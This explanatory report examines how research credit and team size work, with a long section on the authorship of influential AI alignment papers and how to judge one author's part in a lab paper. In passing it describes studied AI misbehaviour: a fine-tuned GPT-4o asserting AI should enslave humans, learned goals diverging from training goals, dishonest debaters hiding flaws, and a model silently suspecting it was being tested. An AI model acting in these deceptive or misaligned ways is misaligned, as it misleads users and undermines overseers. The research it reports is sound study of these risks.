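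Some national rules fall between giving every collaborator full credit and dividing the credit proportionally. Norway's formula for distributing part of its university funding used to give each institution credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. In 2015 the formula changed to the square root of that share. An institution with one of four authors then received credit for half a paper instead of a quarter, which made collaboration more attractive. But the money went to institutions, so the change gave researchers a direct reason to collaborate only if their employers passed the reward on.

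Some researchers still have very high publication counts when credit for each paper is divided equally among its authors. In an October 2026 study of computer science, Li and colleagues identified about 2,500 authors whose equal shares of papers on arXiv in 2025 added up to more than four papers each. Someone who wrote only five-author papers would need more than 20 in a year to reach that level. These authors were 0.8% of those who published, but their shares added up to about 11% of all the papers. Some may lead large, productive groups and others may collect small shares for little work, but it's impossible to tell them apart from the counts alone.

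Higher averages can also mislead people who set publication targets. Li and colleagues followed authors who had been in the top 5% for first-author papers in 2018–2020 and were still publishing as first authors in 2021 and 2025. These authors' mean output rose by about a third between 2021 and 2025, but the median stayed at two papers a year. A university that raised its target in line with the mean would ask for more than most of them had achieved. If it also used full counting, the easiest way to meet the target might be to join more author lists.

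### Conference limits

Limits on each author's submissions would target output per author, which explains little of the recent growth in papers. Li and colleagues divide each paper equally among its authors and attribute 98.9% of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv between 2022 and 2025 to more people publishing, and only 1.1% to higher output per author.

Machine learning conferences have focused on finding enough reviewers. ICLR, one of the largest, required anyone named on three or more submissions to its 2026 meeting to review at least six papers. It also required every submission to have at least one author who had registered to review at least three. ICML, another leading conference, warned in 2026 that it might reject all papers submitted by reviewers who failed in their duties.

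ICLR's 2026 rules give researchers reasons both to add names to author lists and to leave them off. Someone already named on two submissions has a good reason to decline a token place on a third, because they would then have to write at least six reviews. But that minimum stays at six however many more papers they join, so the rule does little to discourage joining a tenth. A team of newcomers can meet the requirement for a registered reviewer by adding an experienced colleague, even one who contributed very little.

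ICLR has gone further for 2027 by limiting each author to one paper on which no author is qualified to review. Its organisers saw much of the recent growth coming from such papers. Suppose two newcomers have written two papers together. They could add a qualified reviewer as an author of one paper, which would lengthen its author list, or put one name on each paper, which would shorten both lists and hide each newcomer's work on the other paper.

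ICLR's 2027 guidelines limit how long a team can wait before deciding who is an author. Authors can reorder their names after the abstract deadline, but they can't add anyone. A senior researcher who follows Gans and Murray's advice to see a junior colleague's contribution before offering coauthorship has to decide by that deadline.

The evidence doesn't show that any of these rules has changed team size. Bikard and colleagues inferred a credit rule from scientists' behaviour and did not observe a change of rule, while Li and colleagues discuss the conference policies but don't test their effects. ICLR announced its 2027 policy only in September 2026. Researchers could compare its author lists before and after the policy with those of a similar conference that kept its old rules. They would also need evidence of who did the work, such as code histories or contributor statements, because a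 team can change the names on a paper without changing how it collaborates.

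## How large were the teams behind influential alignment research, and where did they work?

Most influential alignment papers came from small teams, even at the frontier labs. In a sample of 15 works from 2016 to 2026, the median number of authors was six, and the range was 3 to 51. Researchers at AI companies wrote ten of the works, researchers elsewhere wrote four, and the two groups wrote one together.

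Each of the 15 papers either introduced a problem or method that later researchers took up, or applied an existing method on a much larger scale. They are well-known examples, not a random sample, so the figures are only illustrative, and someone else could reasonably choose different papers. The list omits software tools such as TransformerLens because their contributors keep changing, so there is no fixed number of authors to count.

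### Papers that defined problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had six authors, three from Google Brain and one each from OpenAI, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. It set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the list as a commonly cited taxonomy but argues that it misses aspects of real accidents.

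*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), written by four Berkeley researchers, formally defined alignment as a game between a human and a robot in which only the human knows what counts as success. Both receive the human's reward, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Solving such games took a great deal of computation. Three of the four researchers then joined three others to write *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), which reduced the difficulty by an exponential factor.

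*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) has five authors. It lists no affiliations but acknowledges support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Hubinger and colleagues considered what happens if training produces a system with a goal of its own. For example, an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its designers can't tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors. They named the task of making the learned goal match the training goal the *inner alignment problem*. Their analysis included no experiments, so it needed almost no computing power.

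The most recent example needed access to a strong model. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Eight of the nine authors came from two non-profits, five universities and the UK's AI Security Institute, and the ninth had no affiliation.

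Other researchers began studying this effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, almost immediately. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduces it in GPT-4o and tests open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), by Zhang, Weckauff and two colleagues, found signs that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well it would behave afterwards.

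### Proposals from small teams inside labs

Three people at OpenAI, Irving, Christiano and Amodei, wrote *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. This is one of the best-known ideas for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. The paper is mostly theory, with one small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. The program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the six pixels to reveal.

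Two other lab papers from 2018 made similar proposals. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, also at OpenAI, described *amplification*, in which a person works with several copies of an AI system to supervise a more capable one. Leike and five colleagues at DeepMind wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research plan for learning what users want and then training a system to pursue it.

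Teams in debate research have stayed small. Under the original proposal, an honest debater might have needed an impossibly long calculation to defend a true answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even if the dishonest side uses many more. All three worked at Google DeepMind. Irving was also one of four people who wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), about how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, cites two more papers that improve the rules, each with six authors.

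### Learning from human feedback

The training method behind modern chatbots looks at first like a case of small teams having an idea and large teams developing it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily define it. Three of the six authors worked at DeepMind and two at OpenAI, and the paper gives no affiliation for the other.

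Their method was an early form of the training that OpenAI's contractors later helped with, but people compared short video clips of the system's behaviour instead of written answers. If the *reward model*, the second model that learns from people's choices, gives clips A and B the scores *r_A* and *r_B*, its predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = e^(*r_A*) / (e^(*r_A*) + e^(*r_B*))

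If the scores are 2 and 1, for example, the predicted chance is 73%. The reward model can then score thousands of hours of the system's practice, which no person would have time to watch. In the experiments with human feedback, people spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each standard task, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

In 2020 nine researchers at OpenAI used the same approach to train language models to summarise text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to almost anything a customer might ask, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They describe the work as a direct application of the earlier method. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. All 20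 authors did the work at OpenAI.

Two papers with more authors followed the same year. Anthropic's *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback* has 31 authors, and DeepMind's paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with separate rules for different kinds of harm, has 34.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) then replaced people's judgements about harmful answers with a model's. The model criticised and rewrote its answers according to a short list of principles, and later judged which of two answers fitted the principles better. The paper has 51 authors, all at Anthropic.

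The next major change came from a team of six at Stanford and CZ Biohub, a non-profit research institute. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to learn from people's choices without a separate reward model. The usual training raises an answer's score but penalises the model for moving too far from a fixed *reference model*, the version it started from. Rafailov and colleagues began with a known formula for the best possible model under these conditions and rearranged it to give the score:

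score of an answer = β × log(π / π_ref) + a term that depends only on the question

Here π is the probability that the model gives the answer, π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β is the strength of the penalty. Two answers to the same question share the last term, so it cancels when we compare them. The two probabilities are therefore enough to predict which answer a person will prefer.

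Suppose β is 1, and the model has become twice as likely as the reference model to give answer A and half as likely to give answer B. The predicted odds that a person prefers A to B are then 2 to 0.5, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance. Researchers can adjust the model directly until such predictions fit people's choices, without a reward model or a practice stage. The method worked as well as or better than the usual one on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and two years later there was enough research on it to fill *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

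### Fifteen works compared

The table lists the works by year. "Scaled demonstration" means the main advance was making an existing method work on a larger or more realistic task.

| Year | Work | Authors | Where they worked | Contribution | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues, five safety problems | 6 | Google Brain, OpenAI, two universities | New problems | Categories that later reviews used |
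| 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, cooperative game | 4 | UC Berkeley | New problem | Faster ways to solve the game |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues, human preferences | 6 | DeepMind, OpenAI | Method | Human feedback for language models |
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues, debate | 3 | OpenAI | Proposed method | New debate rules, a safety case |
| 2018 | Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, amplification | 3 | OpenAI | Proposed method | Work on supervising stronger AI |
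| 2018 | Leike and colleagues, reward modelling | 6 | DeepMind | Proposed method | The definition of alignment used for InstructGPT |
| 2019 | Hubinger and colleagues, learned goals | 5 | None printed; MIRI support | New problem | Work on inner alignment |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 9 | OpenAI | Scaled demonstration | The procedure for InstructGPT |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | 20 | OpenAI | Scaled demonstration | Similar training at other labs |
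| 2022 | Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant | 31 | Anthropic | Scaled demonstration | Constitutional AI |
| 2022 | DeepMind's Sparrow | 34 | DeepMind | Scaled demonstration | A comparison for Constitutional AI |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues, Constitutional AI | 51 | Anthropic | Method, at scale | Training from AI feedback |
| 2023 | Rafailov and colleagues, direct optimisation | 6 | Stanford, CZ Biohub | Method | Enough work to fill a survey |
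| 2023 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, efficient debate | 3 | Google DeepMind | Improved method | Further debate rules |
| 2026 | Betley and colleagues, emergent misalignment | 9 | Two non-profits, five universities, UK AI Security Institute | New problem | Replications and studies of the cause |

The four works that defined new problems had 4 to 9 authors, and the four scaled demonstrations had 9 to 34. All four works with at least 20 authors came from labs in 2022 and involved training large language models. But half of the ten lab works had six authors or fewer.

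Some of the 15 works share authors. Dario Amodei is an author of seven and Paul Christiano of six, and eight include at least one of them. Amodei was at Google Brain in 2016, at OpenAI in 2018 and at Anthropic by 2022. Christiano moved from Berkeley to OpenAI and then to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The labs and the outside groups therefore drew on some of the same people, and one researcher could write with two colleagues in one year and fifty in another.

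### Did small teams originate and large teams develop?

The author counts of papers on human feedback grew from 6 in 2017 to 9, 20, 31, 34 and 51. This fits the claim that small teams disrupt and large teams develop, except that the 2017 paper built on an existing idea. Knox and Stone had trained systems from human feedback in 2009, and other groups had trained them from people's comparisons by 2012. Christiano and colleagues, the team of six behind the 2017 paper, say that they followed the same basic approach as one of these groups and that their key contribution was to scale human feedback up to much more complex tasks, which would be development rather than disruption.

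Later papers also don't fit the pattern of small teams introducing ideas and larger teams developing them. Constitutional AI introduced a new method with the longest author list in the table, while six people simplified the usual training in 2023. Debate research has gone through several rounds of development, never with a team of more than six.

A simpler explanation is that some work takes more people. The debate papers mostly prove theorems, which a few specialists can do at any stage. InstructGPT needed a team of contractors, tens of thousands of prompts, and staff who could run one of the largest language models of the time. The extra training took fairly little computing. For the largest model, the main stage used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3. The higher cost came largely from the people and from needing GPT-3 to start with.

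Companies' habits in listing authors also affect the counts, perhaps as much as differences in the work do. Five earlier Anthropic papers cited in Constitutional AI, from 2021 and 2022, cover quite different subjects, but each has between 22 and 46 authors. Anthropic seems to have listed much of its technical staff on each paper, including people who built shared systems. Constitutional AI lists 51 authors, but its contribution statement describes a much smaller core. Jared Kaplan developed the main ideas in discussion with three colleagues, one of whom, Yuntao Bai, ran most of the experiments. At OpenAI, by contrast, three people wrote a 2022 paper on what goes wrong when a system pursues a reward model's score too hard, and seven wrote one on models that criticise their own answers.

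Later human feedback projects were bigger, but that doesn't show that small teams are better at having ideas. Testing this would require comparing small and large teams on projects with similar needs, and the table has too few works for that.

### What each setting offers

Labs offer researchers models that outsiders can't study or change. Ouyang and colleagues could retrain GPT-3 itself, and most of their prompts came from OpenAI's customers. They argue that working on a product in real use gave them feedback on which techniques work, and that more abstract alignment research had lacked this feedback. Bai and colleagues trained models with 52 billion parameters, using software and a computing cluster that coworkers maintained for the whole company. A university group would have had to build or rent all of this before starting.

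Outside groups have found ways around part of this disadvantage. Betley and colleagues could train GPT-4o because OpenAI sells that service. To see how the misalignment developed, they needed to inspect a model repeatedly during training, so they used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which Alibaba Cloud had released for anyone to download. They tested it every ten training steps. Such projects still depend on companies, which can withdraw a service or stop releasing their models.

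The main advantage of working outside a lab is the freedom to choose a topic that helps no product. Hubinger and colleagues wrote about a danger that nobody had clearly observed, in systems that did not yet exist. A company might have paid for that work, but it would have had little commercial reason to. Outsiders can also report a fault in a company's model without its permission. But labs do publish some unwelcome results. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to.

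Research groups that are independent of labs can still depend on outside funders. MIRI supported the work on learned goals, and the Australian government funded the 2026 debate paper. A group that relies on one funder may avoid topics the funder dislikes, just as employees may avoid topics their company dislikes.

### What companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the best count of company research, though it is now more than two years old. It found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It counted papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked there, and put each one in a single category.

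| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Understanding models' internal workings | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately building misaligned models to study | 1 | 1% |
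| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Two topics made up more than three-fifths of the papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies favour research that improves their reputation, helps them comply with regulation or makes their products more useful. Human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. Companies would probably have done much of this research without outside encouragement because it benefits them commercially, though that doesn't make it less valuable for safety.

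Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three topics: safety by design, safety among several AI systems, and building misaligned models to study. Researchers outside the labs discovered emergent misalignment, which is close to the third topic. One example isn't enough to conclude that outsiders generally fill these gaps, and companies may have moved into these topics since 2024.

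Published papers don't show everything that companies study. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may leave a result unpublished because it would help competitors or people trying to defeat its safeguards, or because nobody had time to write it up. A topic with no papers could therefore have a large team working on it.

### How often do labs and outsiders work together?

Only one of the 15 works, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, has authors from both AI companies and universities. Other contact between the two settings appears only in the acknowledgements, so a count of joint papers would not include it. Hubinger and colleagues thanked Christiano and Leike, who had led the 2017 work on human preferences at OpenAI and DeepMind. Bai and colleagues also thanked Christiano, after he had left for a non-profit.

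In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics (the study of present harms such as unfair treatment). They sorted authors by topic, not employer, so their figure doesn't measure how often lab staff write with outsiders. Maganur and Kejriwal sorted papers by employer, but they covered AI as a whole, where joint papers between companies and universities may have little to do with alignment.

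Conference papers also leave out a lot of alignment research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that new safety work often appears as preprints or blog posts without formal peer review. For example, a 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, the worry that a dishonest debater could build an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. A later paper on debate set out to solve it. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and posts, partly to avoid counting the same work twice. Any study that excludes them will probably miss more of the work of people outside universities, who have less need to publish formally.

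### Why the sample can't show what team size does

The table lists only successes, without the number of failures or the cost of each project, so it can't show whether small or large teams are the better investment. Suppose 200 small teams and 20 large teams each try something new, and 6 of the small projects and 3 of the large ones become influential. A list of influential works would contain twice as many from small teams, even though large teams succeeded 15% of the time and small teams 3%. But if each large project cost ten times as much as a small one, the same money would have bought twice as many successes from small teams.

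Hindsight also affects how people describe the successes. The 2017 paper on human preferences looks like a beginning because chatbots later made its method famous. If chatbots had used another method, historians might remember the paper as one more in a long series. Labels such as "new problem" and "scaled demonstration" depend on this kind of judgement, so someone who already believes that small teams originate ideas could apply them in a way that confirms the belief.

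Unpublished work could bias the comparison in either direction. A lab may have discovered a problem years before an outside group described it, in which case the group gets too much credit for originality. Labs may also have abandoned dozens of expensive projects without publishing anything, which would make their large teams look more successful than they were. Independent researchers have unpublished failures too, but they have fewer commercial reasons to hide them.

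Publication dates also complicate the comparison. The earliest works in the table appeared when few people worked on alignment and teams throughout AI were smaller. A new field has to define its problems before anyone can run tests on them at scale, so the problem-defining papers would tend to come early and have shorter author lists even if team size had no effect on originality.

Comparing the same people in different teams would remove some of these differences, as it did in the studies of disruption, but most people have too short a record. Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's data, only 4,564 (22%) had written more than one of the papers. Far fewer will have worked both in a lab and outside one, and those who did may have moved because of the projects they wanted to do. For example, a researcher whose idea needs a large model has a good reason to join a company that owns one.

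### What funders can take from this

A funder has no good reason to favor small or large teams, and would do better to ask what each project needs. Three people can prove a theorem about debate, and adding ten engineers would probably not help. A group testing a training method on a strong model may achieve nothing without an engineer and a large computing budget. The outside works in the table needed anything from almost no computing to a leading commercial model, so a standard grant for a small team would suit some of them badly.

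Funders outside the companies should also consider what the labs would do anyway. Paying for a slightly better form of human feedback adds little if three companies are already working on it. A neglected topic offers more room to make a difference, but it may be neglected because it is unpromising. Delaney and colleagues make this point about their own list and warn against using it alone to choose grants. Anyone who relies on the list today should first repeat the count for the period since July 2024.

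Access to models can matter as much as funding for salaries. Betley and colleagues could not have done their project without one company that let customers train its model and another that gave its model away. Funders could pay for computing and shared engineers, and governments could negotiate access to models that companies have not released. Outside researchers could then work on some questions that only lab staff can study now, while remaining free to choose their topics and publish their results.

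Funders are also well placed to collect the evidence that the table lacks. They know which projects people proposed, how large the teams were, what each project cost and which ones failed. If they kept these records and followed both rejected and successful applicants, researchers could at least calculate success rates. For a stronger test, funders could choose a group of promising small teams, offer a random half of them the money to hire two more people, and compare the results several years later. They would have to count the extra salaries as a cost, because the same money could have paid for another small team.

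## How can one person's part in a frontier-lab paper be judged?

Suppose a funder is considering a grant to an alignment researcher whose best-known work is a paper with 20 authors. The paper shows what the group achieved, but the funder needs to know what this person did and whether they could do it again with different colleagues. An employer or possible collaborator would face the same problem.

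### What a lab paper shows about its authors

One such paper is *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which 20 people at Anthropic published in May. A language model's internal state consists of long lists of numbers that people can't read. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe these numbers in ordinary language, and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction, so a good description had to carry much of the information in the numbers. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found signs that the model sometimes suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

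The authors' names appear in three lines. The first line has six names, and asterisks mark the first three (Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni and Euan Ong) as equal contributors in alphabetical order. The nine names in the second line are also alphabetical. A random ordering of nine names would be alphabetical only once in 362,880 times, so the order almost certainly doesn't reflect who did more. The five names in the last line aren't alphabetical and probably include the senior people who guided the work. Readers can therefore learn more from the line a name is in than from its position within that line.

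A funder who read only the list would conclude that three people did most of the work, in about equal amounts. According to the acknowledgements, Fraser-Taliente invented the original method as a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program. This may be the most useful fact in the paper for judging any one author, yet it appears in a sentence thanking the programme. The equal-contribution mark could still be right, because turning the invention into a tool that worked on Claude may have taken just as much effort, but a funder looking for someone with original ideas would want to know who invented the method.

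The paper's contributor statement has five headings: developing the method, scaling it to production models, applying and evaluating it, writing and presentation, and support and leadership. These distinctions are useful because someone who scaled the method to Claude could be an excellent choice for an engineering job without having shown they can find a new research question. But, like CRediT roles, the headings don't show how much each person did, and "developing" a method can mean inventing it or improving someone else's version.

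The acknowledgements also list 16 Anthropic staff who helped with infrastructure but are not authors. Three of them (Craig Citro, Tom Henighan and Sasha Hydrie) are listed as authors on another Anthropic paper from a month earlier, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). They may have done more for that paper, or its leaders may have been more willing to credit infrastructure work with authorship. An outsider can't tell which, so author lists may not be comparable even between two papers from the same company.

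The meaning of an asterisk varies between Anthropic papers too. In the autoencoder paper it means equal contribution. Sofroniew and colleagues use it for "core research contributors", the first four authors and the last. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a day after the autoencoder paper, it marks only the person to contact with questions. Anyone comparing candidates by their asterisks would need to check each paper's footnote.

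The order of names can also change between versions. When Kantamneni, kitft and colleagues announced the autoencoder paper on the Alignment Forum under the same title, they listed only four people and put Kantamneni first. (The username "kitft" appears to be Fraser-Taliente's.) Kantamneni was the paper's contact and may have been listed first only because he posted the announcement, but someone who read only the forum post could easily take him for the lead author.

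### When the last author has the idea

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) has a more revealing contributor statement. The paper tested whether AI models' scores on safety benchmarks mostly reflect their general ability, and found that this was true of about half the benchmarks. Richard Ren and Steven Basart, listed first among the 12 authors and marked as equal contributors, led the technical implementation and did most of the engineering. Dan Hendrycks, the last author, contributed the idea, suggested experiments and made all the major decisions about how to frame and present the paper. He also wrote the sections that set out arguments for and against each area of safety research.

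The statement corrects what a reader might have guessed from the usual convention alone, that Hendrycks supervised the project and the first authors shaped it. An employer has good evidence that Ren and Basart can run a large evaluation, but has learned little about how well they choose research questions, because they were given a question to start with on this project. That isn't evidence that they lack ideas of their own.

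The statement also shows that middle authors can have very different roles. Four worked as research engineers, and three others, listed eighth, ninth and eleventh, gave general advice.

Even this statement leaves the paper's origin unclear. Ren and colleagues thank Kamilė Lukošiūtė, who is not an author, for early experiments that led to the paper. Her results may have prompted Hendrycks's idea, or she may have been testing an idea he already had. A funder who wanted to know where the project came from would have to ask them both.

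### How much the wording can settle

Some contribution statements show roughly how much people did. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), an alignment paper, three leaders conducted "the vast majority of the experiments" and led the writing. Three other people helped with early versions of the tests, and one of the senior supervisors gave close input throughout. A reader can easily tell the leaders from someone who helped for a few weeks, but can't calculate each person's percentage of the work.

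Contribution statements can also distinguish between people listed as equal authors. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes software for automating research and has three shared first authors. All three helped to start the project and contributed core ideas, but Robert Lange led it, wrote the core code for experiments and led the writing. Luca Grillotti led the development of a tool for illustrations, and Yutaro Yamada led the preparation of a conference paper.

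Other contribution statements give credit too generously to be informative. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) credits at least three people with leading the writing. They may have led different parts of it, or the team may have wanted to avoid ranking them.

A person's part can also grow after the first version appears. *The Pain Axis* (2026), on how language models represent harm to themselves, lists contributions by version. One author, CB, first reviewed the results and found flaws in the early analyses, then designed and ran follow-up experiments for the second version and further controls for the third. A reader of only the first version would underestimate CB's part in the current one.

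The acknowledgements are worth reading as well as the contributor statement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), for example, states in its acknowledgements that Charlie Griffin and Martin Soto "contributed substantially to the core content".

### Do many middle authorships count against a junior researcher?

Nathan Lambert, who helps hire researchers at the non-profit institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs* that being a middle author on too many papers is "a small but clear negative signal" for a junior researcher. In his experience, too many people take small parts in many projects before showing they can study one problem in depth. He advises them to turn down offers to join more projects.

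His argument is strongest when the small projects take time away from a larger one. A student who spends three weeks on each of ten papers has used 30 weeks, which might have been enough to lead a project of their own.

But the number of middle authorships also depends on things a junior researcher doesn't control. A company that lists its staff generously will give them more middle authorships for the same work, and an employee may not be free to refuse a manager's request. An engineer who spends two years improving one evaluation tool might become a middle author on every paper that uses it, and a hiring committee that counted middle authorships would mistake this depth in a single area for a lack of focus. If many employers adopted Lambert's rule, junior researchers would also have a reason to refuse useful work or leave their names off papers.

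A better rule is to look for at least one project that the candidate led, and to give middle authorships little weight in either direction. If two candidates have each led two equally good papers, eight additional middle authorships shouldn't count against one of them. If neither has led a project, eight middle authorships don't make up for that. Lambert himself calls the signal small, and he bases it on his experience of hiring and mentoring, not on data about how candidates later performed.

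### Which further evidence is most useful?

The best evidence depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The table ranks six kinds of evidence from most to least useful for judging whether someone can find a good idea and carry it out with new colleagues.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Sole or small-team work | The person can take a project from a question to a result | Overlooking a supervisor's help, or taking one lucky result for skill |
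| Specific accounts from several collaborators | Which ideas and decisions came from the person | Loyalty, rivalry, or a story the team has agreed on |
| Later work without the same team | The person's success doesn't depend on particular colleagues | Crediting the person for inherited tools or strong new colleagues |
| Research notes | What the person thought before the outcome was known | Seeing only the notes that worked out or that a lab allows out |
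| Code history | Who changed the code, and when | Counting lines instead of judging their importance |
| Talks with unscripted questions | How well the person understands the work now | Mistaking fame or fluency for understanding |

Small-team work is the first evidence to consider because few other people could have been responsible for it. It is less informative about someone whose main strength is coordinating large projects. For a coordinating job, detailed accounts from collaborators would be better evidence. Collaborators can also report things that no document records, for example that a project was stuck for two months until the candidate noticed a fault in the data.

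In November 2026 Dan Mossing, the autoencoder paper's fourth author, published a follow-up, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), with Marco Bazzani, who was not an author of the original. They built new tests of the method, changed it so that it made fewer false claims, and found that training it for longer could make it worse at some auditing tasks. The follow-up is good evidence that Mossing can work on the method without the other 19 authors. It's weaker evidence of how much he did for the original, and Bazzani, as first author, may have done most of the new work.

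Research notes can credit people whom a major paper mentions only in passing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) collects early findings from its interpretability researchers, including points too minor for a paper. One June note lists Ben Thompson as one of its three authors, while the autoencoder paper names Thompson only among the 16 people thanked for infrastructure. Private notes can be even better evidence if they have reliable dates, because the writer couldn't yet know which ideas would succeed. But a lab researcher usually can't show them to an outsider.

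Labs also keep most of their code private, so an evaluator often can't see its history. When the history is available, the size of a change is a poor guide to its value. Someone who deletes ten lines to fix a fault that was spoiling every experiment may have contributed more than someone who adds 10,000.

A long interview tests understanding better than a prepared talk. Amanda Askell, the primary author of the document that sets out Claude's values, discussed it at length on a podcast from Lawfare and the University of Texas School of Law. In their introduction, the hosts repeat what Anthropic has already made public about her role. An evaluator would learn more from how a guest explains the options their team rejected or responds to an unexpected objection. Even good answers wouldn't prove that the guest came up with an idea, because a person can thoroughly understand an idea that someone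 else had.

The Matthew effect can distort every item in the table. Lambert, who has benefited from working in public, observes that people often overestimate the technical ability of those who do. Someone equally good inside a closed lab may have no public reputation.

### Updating on a contributor statement

An evaluator can weigh a piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the candidate had been central to the project than if they had not. In a made-up example, two of a paper's 20 authors were central, so an author chosen at random has a 10% chance of being one of them. The contributor statement lists the candidate as a developer of the method, and the evaluator thinks a central author is four times as likely as any other author to be listed that way.

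A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by four gives odds of 4 to 9, so the new probability is

4 / (4 + 9) = 31%

Counting people gives the same answer. Among 100 such authors, 10 were central. If 80% of those 10 and 20% of the other 90 have an entry like this, that makes 8 central authors and 18 others, so 8 of the 26 people with such an entry, or 31%, were central.

The candidate is now three times as likely as before to have been central, but probably still wasn't. This estimate depends heavily on the evaluator's guess about the strength of the evidence. If the entry were only twice as likely for a central author as for any other, the probability that the candidate was central would be 18%, and if it were eight times as likely, 47%.

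Suppose the team leader then writes a reference that also describes the candidate as central. If the reference were independent evidence of the same strength, the odds would rise to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. But the leader probably wrote or approved the contributor statement too. If the leader overrates the candidate, perhaps because the candidate talks most in meetings, both documents will contain the same mistake. A reference that only repeats the statement therefore adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay close to 31%.

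The leader's reference can still help if it adds something new that the evaluator can check, such as a dated message in which the candidate proposed the key experiment. An account from an engineer who worked with the candidate every day and had no part in writing the statement would help more. If the evaluator judges that account to be three times as likely for a central author as for a non-central one, the odds that the candidate was central rise from 4:9 to 12:9, a probability of 57%. Accounts from three engineers would not justify tripling the odds three times if all three had formed their views from the leader's presentations.

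### Doing much of the work and being hard to replace

A person can be central to a project even if somebody else would soon have done the same thing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes Chalnev and the Anthropic team as independent inventors. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar system in 2023, and Roger later gave the Anthropic project advice and ideas.

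The basic method would therefore probably have appeared in 2026 even without Fraser-Taliente, so his counterfactual contribution to its invention was probably small. This doesn't weaken the evidence of his ability, because finding a good idea independently is just as hard when someone else is finding it too. An employer who wants more ideas should be equally impressed.

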